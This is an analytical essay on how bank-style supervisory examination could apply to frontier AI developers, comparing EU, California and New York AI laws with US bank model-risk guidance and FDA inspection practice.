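# How Examination Practice Would Shape the Oversight of Frontier AI

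## What supervisory examination is and where frontier AI law leaves room for it

In a supervisory examination, government officials with access to non-public information review a company and use their judgment to decide what to require of it. US bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work this way. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, has no such tradition, but the European Union, California and New York now have laws that place duties on frontier developers, the companies that train these models. Legislators wrote many of these duties in general terms, such as keeping cybersecurity "adequate" or assessing risks that are "foreseeable and material". Much of what these terms mean in practice will depend on which companies officials examine, what they ask, and which answers they accept.

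*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Peter Wills for the research organisation GovAI, describes supervision as access to non-public information combined with discretion to act on it. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview staff at any level and ask for more data when something looks odd. Their responses can range from informal advice to delaying product launches to formal enforcement. Access and discretion are hard to separate. Wide access already involves discretion, because an official who may ask for anything has to choose what to ask for, as *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out. And officials with full access but no power to compel would have little leverage when a company disagreed with them.

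Supervision is easy to confuse with other regulatory methods because most regulators combine them. In rulemaking, an agency writes requirements in advance for every firm of a certain kind, whereas an examiner looks at one firm and decides how those requirements apply to it. A licensing authority decides whether a firm may start operating or a product may go on sale, while examiners keep coming back afterwards. Auditors check a firm against a standard that someone else set, and usually cannot make it change anything. Supervisors can ask questions without suspecting a breach, whereas litigation begins once somebody suspects one or has suffered harm, and a judge decides the case, mostly in public.

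*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes how the Federal Reserve checks that a bank has sound processes for finding and managing its own risks, and leaves responsibility for those risks with the bank. Its examiners mostly don't measure the risks themselves, but they do examine the underlying data on especially important questions, or when they suspect that the bank has misled them. An AI supervisor who copied this approach would start with a developer's procedures for testing models, and might repeat a test whose result looked surprising.

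### Banks, medical devices and personal data

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency examines banks, as do the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, alongside state agencies. Federal statutes let their examiners inspect a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers, and in the worst cases the bank can lose its deposit insurance. Examiners watch the largest banks almost constantly. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important bank holding companies, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, and they spent most of their time reading reports from the banks, some of which arrived daily.

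The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the makers of medical devices. Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets its investigators enter a factory at reasonable times and look at equipment, processes and many records, but excludes some material, such as pricing data. After an inspection, the agency can issue a public warning letter or block imports, but it has to go to court through the Department of Justice for a seizure, an injunction or a prosecution. Many devices also need the FDA's permission before they go on sale, so the agency combines inspection with licensing.

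Data protection authorities in EU countries enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. They can demand information, carry out audits, enter premises and order a company to stop using data. For the most serious violations, they can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Their cases often begin with a complaint or a reported data breach, so their work is closer to litigation than bank examination is. The GDPR already applies directly to AI companies when they handle personal data.

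Banking fits Wills's definition best, but it is an imperfect comparison for AI because banks and their examiners share measures of risk, such as value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should only rarely exceed. There is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* treats this as a reason to prefer flexible supervision over fixed rules. That argument has some merit, but without an agreed measure, an examiner will also find it harder to show that a demand is more than a personal opinion.

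### Duties in the three AI laws

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the EU AI Act's basic duties for providers of general-purpose AI models: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content. Heavier duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also put a model in the category by its own decision.

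Providers of these models have four further duties under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*:

- They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether the risks come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it.
- They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay".
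- They must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

A provider may rely on a code of practice to show that it complies. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must satisfy the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) put the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission can ask for documents under the EU AI Act's *Article 91*. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model, with access that can extend to source code. So EU officials have both of Wills's elements and have begun to use them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk,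 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission an oddly structured power to demand changes. The Commission may request "appropriate measures" to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties and the rules on EU representatives, but that clause omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. To request mitigation of a systemic risk, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". Yet it may ask a provider to restrict or recall a model wherever that is "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, Article 93 therefore requires more groundwork for a mitigation request than for the harsher step of requesting a restriction or recall.

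California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026 and works mainly by requiring developers to publish information. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The Act's main duties fall on large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and the security of its unreleased models. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment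 of catastrophic risk from using its models in-house.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold.

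New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law. The two states require nearly identical frameworks, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical. However, California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it.

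New York is stricter on timing and repeat violations. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and penalties rise to $3 million for violations after the first. A developer that wants to report on in-house risks less often than quarterly needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, and must share the cost of running the scheme, much as banks pay fees to their supervisors. The filing resembles a licence, but the Act has no procedure for refusing a filing on safety grounds.

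Neither state law expressly lets officials examine a developer the way bank examiners examine a bank. California's Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports. The New York office can do the same and can write regulations that require more reports. Neither statute mentions a right to interview staff, attend meetings or test a model. The attorneys general keep their ordinary investigative powers, but an investigation of that kind is a step towards litigation and starts only once someone suspects a violation.

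### The words that someone has to interpret

All three laws leave decisions open that no reader could settle from the text alone.

| Law | Wording | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "systemic risk" | Whether a harm would have a "significant impact" on the EU market and could spread "at scale" |
| EU AI Act | "state of the art" | Which tests of a model are good enough this year |
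| EU AI Act | "appropriate measures" | How much a provider must change, and how soon |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | "foreseeable and material" | Whether a disaster without precedent is likely enough to count |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | use a model "extensively internally" | How much in-house use calls for a review of the risks |
| RAISE Act | "reasonable belief" | When the 72 hours for reporting an incident begin |

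The developer answers these questions first. Under the state laws, its answers also become part of the standard, because a large developer breaks the law if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This gives an attorney general something definite to enforce, but a company that follows an undemanding framework may face little risk of enforcement. An official who thought the framework's capability thresholds were far too high would have to argue that it was not a "compliant document", and the statutes offer little support for that argument.

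Precise wording can also narrow oversight. In both states, the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. EU officials have more discretion because "serious incident" is a looser term, but they must decide which incidents are serious enough to qualify.

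### Wills's case for supervising frontier developers

Wills would give supervisors access to companies first and set detailed requirements later. A legislature would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless the company submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports, then ask for more if something concerned them. For a while they might do little more than share good safety practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. The scheme supervises companies, which fits the view of Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

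Detailed rules for a fast-changing technology go out of date quickly, and Wills regards the most serious risks as still largely speculative, so a legislature that fixed the rules now could burden developers without making anyone safer. Courts applying ordinary liability law deal poorly with harms to a whole society, such as those from AI help with weapons development. Supervisors can learn as they go, tighten their demands when they have reason to, and find out about models that a company uses but has not announced. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* emphasizes this last ability because developers concentrate their safety testing around releases, while the worst dangers may come from unreleased models doing AI research inside the company.

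Supervision of this kind is expensive. The essay counts three to six US companies at the AI frontier, compared with 54 US nuclear plants and eight bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve's fullest regime, so the number to supervise looks manageable for now. It also warns that intensive supervision in banking and nuclear power doesn't prove there are good reasons for it.

Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the longer article behind the proposal, reserves supervision for cases that meet three conditions: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve the goal. The first condition is hard to show. California and New York rely on publication, incident reports and penalties, and it is early to say that this approach has failed, since one of those laws is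 less than a year old and the other is not yet in force. The third condition depends on how examiners behave in practice, and experience from older fields can help in judging that.

Wills concedes several weaknesses. Capture, in which regulators come to favour the firms they oversee, is probably the worst, because close contact and private decisions encourage it and because AI companies can pay far more than a government. Wills lists remedies from banking and nuclear power. Agencies can move supervisors to a different company at least every five years, make them wait several years before they take a job with a firm they oversaw, appoint a devil's advocate, or share the work with other agencies. They can also carry out more horizontal reviews, which examine one subject at several firms together. But rotation wastes supervisors' knowledge of a particular company, and a long wait before an industry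 job could deter the experts that an agency struggles to hire.

Wills's reply to the concern about arbitrary decisions seems weaker. Two companies with the same problem may be treated differently, and neither may know in advance what a supervisor expects. Wills proposes careful institutional design and hiring, which is sensible but not very specific. Horizontal reviews would help here too, since unequal treatment is easier to spot when the same team looks at several firms.

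An agency's scope tends to widen over time. Legislators give a capable agency new concerns, such as privacy or discrimination, and it pays less attention to the gravest risks. Wills wants a mandate limited to the most serious risks. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* adds that the other concerns need their own regulators, but acknowledges that this would be hard to achieve. To keep shared information secure, the same essay proposes that supervisors inspect a model's inner workings at the company's offices and never take away a copy of the weights. This addresses the risk to the weights, the most valuable target, but would not protect an agency's own notes on what a model can do. Dividing the work among several agencies, one of the remedies for capture, would put those notes in more places.

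Companies can also hide things from supervisors. Supervisors depend on the company to sort and summarise what they see, and no rule stops employees from talking privately. The essay replies that every other kind of regulator would see even less. That comparison seems right, but it leaves open how much a supervisor would miss.

### Six stages from a risk to its correction

An examiner's work makes people safer only if a risk passes through all six stages in order. Suppose a developer's unreleased model has become very good at breaking into corporate networks. This is a dangerous capability, meaning one that could cause severe harm.

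1. The law covers the risk. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the harm could reach the statutory scale.
2. Officials select the developer, and this part of its work, for review.
3. An examiner asks about the capability. Questions about release procedures alone could miss a model that the company uses only in-house.
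4. The examiner recognises the answer as a problem, which takes enough technical knowledge to tell a worrying test result from an ordinary one.
5. The examiner escalates the problem, and superiors decide whether to back the finding or let it rest.
6. The developer corrects the problem, and somebody checks that the correction worked.

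## How a general legal duty becomes an examiner's question: model risk in banks

US bank examiners can ask a bank for a list of every quantitative model it uses, from the formula that prices a loan to the software that looks for money laundering. The law behind that request, section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, does not mention models. It lets federal agencies act against a bank that engages in an "unsafe or unsound practice". Congress left the phrase undefined, and regulators adopted a general definition only in 2026. Before then, agency staff worked out what the duty meant for models, publishing first supervisory guidance, which describes good practice but does not itself have the force of law, and then a manual for examiners. An EU official deciding whether an AI developer's cybersecurity is "adequate" starts from a similarly general phrase.

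### From the statute to the model inventory

The Federal Reserve examines banks for "safety and soundness". When its examiners think a subject needs guidance, it publishes a Supervision and Regulation Letter, or SR letter, which explains its views to banks and its own staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes this process in a 2019 legal opinion, *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*.

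The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, a letter on model risk management, in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Model risk management means a bank's controls against harm from quantitative models that are wrong or misused. Banks had been using more models, partly because of new capital rules, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, traces the letter to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crash, banks relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together, and too few people inside the banks challenged the results.

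The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a manual of about 100 pages, turned the guidance into instructions for examiners. An examiner planning a review first read the bank's audit reports, the notes from earlier examinations and the list of unresolved problems. The examiner next read the bank's policies and board minutes, and discussed with managers what had changed, such as new models, suppliers or data sources. The examiner then chose which of the manual's procedures to follow, and rarely needed all of them.

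In one procedure, the examiner verified that the bank kept an up-to-date inventory of its models and had made somebody responsible for it. The manual suggested 23 items for the inventory, including each model's owner, its purpose, any restrictions on its use, its known problems, the dates of past and planned checks, and whether its results fed into another model. The examiner also read a sample of the bank's validation reports, and at the end rated its model risk management as strong, satisfactory, insufficient or weak. Because examiners mostly see the models in the inventory, the bank's decision about what counts as a model largely determines what they review.

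### What SR 11-7 asked banks to do

SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defined a model broadly, as almost any quantitative method that used theory and assumptions to turn data into a numerical estimate. It explained that a model can do harm because it contains errors or because people misuse it, for instance by relying on it in conditions that its developers never considered. Banks were to keep an inventory of the models they were using, were developing or had recently retired, and to review each one at least once a year.

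Validation, which meant checking that a model performed as intended, had three parts. Validators examined the model's design and the evidence for it. They monitored the model in use, since a change in products or markets could make it unreliable. They also compared its outputs with actual results, which bankers call back-testing. Suppose a bank uses value at risk to estimate the daily loss that its traders should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed that estimate two or three times. If they exceed it twelve times, the model almost certainly understates the risk.

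The guiding principle of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", critical scrutiny of a model by independent reviewers with the incentives, competence and influence to get it changed. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the model has poor incentives, and the guidance suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their criticism, as Sullivan & Cromwell note. Influence is harder for an outsider to judge, because a bank can employ excellent reviewers and ignore them. The 2021 manual therefore had examiners consider whether validators had the authority to challenge developers and to take unresolved problems higher up.

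### How banks came to treat the guidance as a requirement

Formally, a bank could depart from SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve told GAO in 2019 that its SR letters are not binding. But SR 11-7 ended with a statement that all banking organisations "should ensure" that their policies were consistent with its "supervisory expectations", and the officials who held those expectations also rated the banks.

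GAO concluded that the letter was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. The Federal Reserve had not submitted it. GAO accepted that the guidance was non-binding, but found that it had a "substantial impact" because it could lead banks to change how they operated. The American Banker article treats this as a finding that SR 11-7 carried "full supervisory expectation regardless of its label", which goes further than the opinion. GAO was classifying a document under one statute, mostly from its wording, and did not study how examiners had used it.

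Better evidence comes from a correction the OCC issued in 2025, telling community banks that its guidance had never required them to validate their models every year. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes this as a response to earlier misreadings, and adds that examiners would not criticise a bank solely for how often it validated its models, provided its approach suited its risks. The OCC would hardly have needed to give that assurance unless some banks or examiners had thought annual validation was mandatory. Even Sullivan & Cromwell, which notes that SR 11-7 was formally non-binding, writes that it "required" banks to review or validate each model annually.

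The manual probably contributed to this. Compliance staff could see from it which items an examiner would check. A bank that did things differently had to persuade an official who could respond with a matter requiring attention (MRA), a confidential finding that examiners expect the bank to correct. Banks may often have found it easier to do the annual review than to argue for an alternative.

### What changed in April 2026

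On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter and looser document, SR 26-2. The OCC also withdrew its 2021 manual on model risk.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that uses theory to produce estimates | Only a "complex" method; simple arithmetic and most rule-based software fall outside |
| Harm in view | Bad consequences of wrong or misused outputs, including damage to reputation | "Adverse financial consequences" |
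| Banks in view | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Inventory | Banks "should maintain" one | "Common industry practice" |
| Vendors' models | Evidence from the vendor, validation by the bank and a plan for losing the vendor | Understanding and monitoring the model; no mention of a contingency plan |
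| Departures from the guidance | No statement about the consequences | No supervisory criticism |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The guidance retains effective challenge but now words its three conditions as expertise, independence and organisational standing. The narrower definition of a model may matter more in practice, because a bank can take a tool off its inventory once the tool no longer meets that definition. The guidance is "expected to be most relevant" to banks above the $30 billion threshold, but it may also apply to a smaller bank with many complex models or unusual activities.

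The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act on violations of law and on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". If a bank let a lending model run for five years without an independent check, an examiner applying the earlier guidance, SR 11-7, could point to the missing annual reviews. Under the revised guidance, SR 26-2, the examiner has to show that the neglect was itself unsafe or that it broke some other law. The agencies can still act against the same conduct, but examiners can no longer rely on a departure from the guidance alone. Sullivan & Cromwell expects the protection to cover departures that have a sound risk-based rationale, although the quoted sentence contains no such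 condition.

A second footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by taking actions, because the agencies consider these systems "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's general risk management should guide its choice of controls for them. The withdrawn manual was more definite, listing chatbots among banks' uses of AI and matching controls to the importance of the task, whether or not the system counted as a model. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks still had to face these risks. The American Banker article predicted that examiners would keep asking about testing and effective challenge for AI agents, on grounds of safety and soundness.

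### The AI questions in 2026 bank examinations

Examiners were indeed asking about AI by June. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report, relied on three unnamed people. They said that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun, in routine examinations, to ask banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk work such as lending, identity checks on customers and sanctions screening. The questions covered several kinds of control:

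- whether vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards, and whether the bank could leave a vendor after a safety breach
- how people oversee the system, and who has the authority to intervene
- whether the bank has a "kill switch" to shut the system down
- whether the system can reach or infer data that the bank did not mean it to have.

Only one of the three people said that AI comes up in every examination. The OCC did not respond to Reuters and the Federal Reserve declined to comment, so this account lacks official confirmation. The people also said that examiners were gathering information and were not yet restricting particular uses. By October, regulators seem to have become stricter. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said that banking regulators were stepping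 up efforts to contain AI risks.

Examiners could ask about AI agents so soon after the guidance excluded them because they could still rely on consumer protection law, guidance about vendors and the general duty to run a bank safely. But they had no published account of good practice for these systems. In April the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that the agencies planned a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

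In September, a group representing state bank regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners can use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argued the same month that examiners already had usable tools and did not need to wait for new rules.

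In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. It calls the technology "super intelligence", the term for AI that a recent executive order introduced (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The framework has sixteen components, including permitted uses, human control, vendors, testing and independent challenge. It grades a system more by the consequences of failure, the power the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

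The OCC says that the framework creates no expectations for banks and that banks need not assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks may well do so anyway, because the document is public and lists what an examiner might ask. For the same reasons, the 2021 manual came to influence banks that it did not formally address.

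### One AI agent under the old guidance, the new guidance and the June questions

A hypothetical bank with $80 billion in assets uses screening software that compares payments with official sanctions lists and raises an alert when a name looks similar. The bank adds an AI agent that runs on an outside developer's language model. The agent reads the customer's file, closes the alerts it classifies as false and passes the rest to an employee.

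Under SR 11-7, the bank would first have had to decide whether the agent was a model. If the agent gave each alert a probability score, it probably was. If it only chose between "close" and "escalate", the bank could have argued that the agent produced no quantitative estimate. That argument would not have helped much, because SR 11-7 also called for "a rigorous control process" for more qualitative methods. An examiner would probably have looked for an inventory entry, test results from the vendor and a plan in case the bank lost the vendor. The most useful question would have been how often the agent closed an alert it should have escalated. The bank could have found out by rechecking a sample of closed alerts. Banks already used similar samples to look for suspicious payments their software had missed.

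SR 26-2 does not cover the agent. It may not cover the screening software either, if that software follows fixed matching rules with no statistical theory behind them. Two consecutive automated decisions could then fall outside the guidance, even at a bank far above the $30 billion threshold. The bank must still choose controls for both, but it largely sets its own standard. If the agent cleared a payment to a sanctioned company, the agencies could act on the violation of law, but only after the money had been sent.

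Under the June questions, examiners would look at the agent again, since sanctions screening is one of the uses they wanted banks to map. They would ask who can switch the agent off, which customer data it can reach and what the bank would do if the vendor had a breach. None of the reported questions covers the agent's error rate, so a bank could answer them all well without knowing how many real matches its agent had closed. The OCC's November framework is closer to the old SR 11-7 question because it includes testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge.

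### How far model risk examination carries over to frontier developers

The model inventory would transfer well to frontier AI. An examiner who asked a developer to list its models in training, in use and retired could learn of a model that the company uses only in-house. Effective challenge would transfer too, since the examiner could ask who outside the team that trained a model reviewed its dangerous capabilities, and whether that person had ever delayed a release. The AI examiner would have one advantage over a bank examiner, because a developer has the code, data and methods behind its own models, while a bank often cannot obtain them for a vendor's model.

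The comparison is much weaker on who gets hurt. A bank that misprices its loans loses its own money, so its managers have their own reason to want good models. SR 26-2 builds on that interest by letting a bank decide how much scrutiny a model deserves based on its purpose and its "exposure", which it can measure by the size of the portfolio involved. If a frontier developer ranked its models this way, an unreleased research model with no customers would come near the bottom, even if it could break into corporate networks.

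Banks are among the outsiders whom frontier AI could harm. According to the Daily Record report, regulators were trying to judge how banks were coping with Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could exploit weaknesses in their older software. A bank could be attacked with someone else's model even if it managed all its own perfectly.

Bank supervision does sometimes protect outsiders. Bank failures hurt depositors and other banks, and the 2021 manual had examiners consider whether lending models discriminated against customers. But those questions about discrimination had their own legal basis in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, and model risk management alone might not have produced them. An AI examiner would likewise need a law that covers harm to the public. The EU AI Act does this through its duties on systemic risk, and California and New York do it through their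 definitions of catastrophic risk.

Back-testing transfers worst to frontier AI. A value-at-risk model produces a forecast every trading day, so a year of results is enough to expose a bad model. Suppose a developer puts the chance of its model causing a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per year. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% if that estimate is right and about 90% if the true chance is ten times higher. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore barely help an examiner judge whether the estimate was right, and a developer may replace its models several times a year.

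Banks have faced a milder form of this problem. Nobody knows how much money laundering passes through a bank, so its staff often cannot back-test a detection model and have to check samples instead. Where validation tools were limited, SR 11-7 told banks to pay closer attention to a model's limits, inform senior management fully and consider restricting the model's use. That advice suits frontier AI fairly well. A developer can also use a practice network to test whether a model can break in, without waiting for a real attack. Such a test measures the model's capability but does not show how likely anyone is to use it for harm. An AI examiner would have to judge that likelihood with far less data than a bank examiner has.

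Agencies can also withdraw guidance, as they did with SR 11-7 after fifteen years. Bank examiners could then still rely on the ban on unsafe or unsound practices. If guidance on frontier AI were withdrawn, EU officials could rely on the general duties in Article 55 of the AI Act, but officials in California and New York would have little beyond each developer's own framework.

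## How agencies decide which firms and risks to examine

Agencies never have enough staff to look at everything, so they draw up an examination plan that sets out which firms to examine, how often, and on what subject. An examiner can ask a bank for its model inventory only if the bank is on that plan. Most plans draw on fixed cycles, risk scores, firm size, recent incidents and available staff. Bank regulators and the FDA weigh these factors very differently.

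### Cycles and ratings in bank examination

The Federal Reserve first sorts firms by size. According to its *Supervisory Developments* (June 2026), at the end of 2025 it supervised 3,316 community banking organisations with less than $10 billion in assets each, and eight global systemically important banks that together held $16.7 trillion, nearly half the assets under its supervision. Examiners continuously monitor every firm with $100 billion or more in assets, and typically examine each one several times a year. A smaller bank in satisfactory condition generally gets a new rating every 12 to 18 months.

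The rating serves as the risk score and traditionally runs from 1 (least concern) to 5. In the years up to 2014, a bank holding company with less than $10 billion in assets, a simple structure and a rating of 1 or 2 had to be examined only once every two years. Companies with a worse rating, a complex structure or more assets had to be examined at least once a year. Examiners mostly kept to these minimums, but they examined about 20% of the companies on the two-year schedule more often. Because the rating is based on earlier examinations, it can be out of date for a bank that has changed quickly.

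Within a cycle, examiners can add a targeted examination of one known or suspected risk at one bank, or a horizontal review of one subject at several banks at once. The Federal Reserve used to include nearly all large banks below the top eight in horizontal reviews. In 2026 it moved to smaller groups of similar firms, and it now decides each year whether a review's benefits outweigh its costs. The Miami Herald's *Factbox-How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision* (2026), a Reuters summary, describes the change more bluntly, as a halt to horizontal reviews of large banks unless the Federal Reserve's leadership considers them critically necessary. Banks had complained that the reviews were fishing expeditions, in which examiners looked for problems unprompted. That description is fair, but looking for problems unprompted is also the main reason to hold the reviews, since examiners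 who plan only around known problems will keep finding the same ones.

Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC as Acting Comptroller until February 2025, wrote in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that supervisors traditionally set priorities once a year and carried most of them over from the last cycle. An examination can take a team of up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks. Hsu proposes that agencies update their priorities continuously, reserve full examinations for the larger risks, and cover the rest with automated checks and routine monitoring. That seems sensible for a fast-moving subject, although constant changes to the plan also make it easier to drop an awkward examination unnoticed.

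Staffing limits how much an agency can examine. The FDIC's workforce fell by about 20% in a year, from more than 6,300 to just over 5,000 by January 2026, according to an inspector general's review covered in American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns* (2026). Banking Dive reported from the same review that 17% of the remaining staff could retire. Regulators have responded to limited resources partly by relying on each other's work. The Federal Reserve has told its examiners to use other agencies' work wherever they reasonably can, and to rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that a problem has been fixed if the audit function is good enough. This avoids duplicated work, but it also removes a second chance to catch what the first reviewer missed.

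### How the FDA picks device plants

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the FDA to inspect device plants on a schedule based on risk, and most plants have no fixed inspection cycle. The schedule must account for the inherent danger of the product, the plant's history of recalls, and its record of past inspections. A maker of pacemakers should therefore be inspected more often than a maker of bandages.

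The FDA's numbers are very different from those in banking. Its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* lists 29,178 device establishments registered in fiscal year 2025, more than half of them abroad. The law firm Reed Smith's *FDA inspections in 2025* reports about 2,330 device inspections of all types that year, or roughly one for every twelve or thirteen establishments. Coverage also depends heavily on location. The FDA's own count comes to about one inspection for every eight registered drug and device establishments in the United States and one for every thirty in China. That count omits some types of inspection, including those of plants that make only the lowest-risk devices, so actual coverage is somewhat higher.

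Only 355 of the 3,732 inspections in the FDA's count were "for cause", meaning that a complaint or other sign of trouble prompted them, and the rest were routine. EU data protection authorities, by contrast, often start from a complaint.

GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) examined 3,934 recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and found that manufacturers had identified the problem in 96% of them and the FDA in 4%. These figures could understate the value of routine visits, because manufacturers may look harder for defects if they know an investigator might turn up. An agency that plans its visits only from manufacturers' incident reports can also miss problems that go unreported. In one of GAO's examples, an FDA investigator at a plant discovered in 2023 that a warming blanket for hypothermia patients had burned people's skin, and that the manufacturer had not reported the burns as the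 law required.

Staffing limits the FDA too. The agency's device programme grew from 1,570 full-time posts in 2008 to 2,540 in 2024, according to GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities*, published in February 2026. But fees from device makers paid for much of that growth, and they go largely towards reviewing new products. The law does not explicitly let the FDA spend them on safety work in general once a device is on sale. In March 2025 the government announced a cut of about 3,500 posts across the agency. GAO had already found that the FDA was doing fewer inspections of drug plants and clinical research because investigators were leaving, and that training a new clinical research investigator can take two to three years. It did not publish an equivalent finding for device plants, so the effect there is less certain.

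Congress took the opposite approach in food safety and set a fixed number of inspections in law. The target for foreign food plants reached 19,200 inspections a year. The FDA's highest annual total was 1,727, in 2019, and the agency considers the target unachievable, as GAO reported in January 2025. Within the United States, nearly a third of the food inspections that the FDA counted towards its legal mandate between 2018 and 2023 were visits in which investigators could not complete an inspection, for instance because the plant was not operating that day. A legislature that wanted annual examinations of AI developers would also have to fund enough examiners to carry them out.

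### Whether more attention makes banks safer

The effect of examination is hard to measure because examiners spend the most time on the banks in the most trouble. Simply comparing heavily and lightly examined banks can make examination look useless or even harmful. Economists have looked instead for banks that received more or less attention for reasons unrelated to their own risk.

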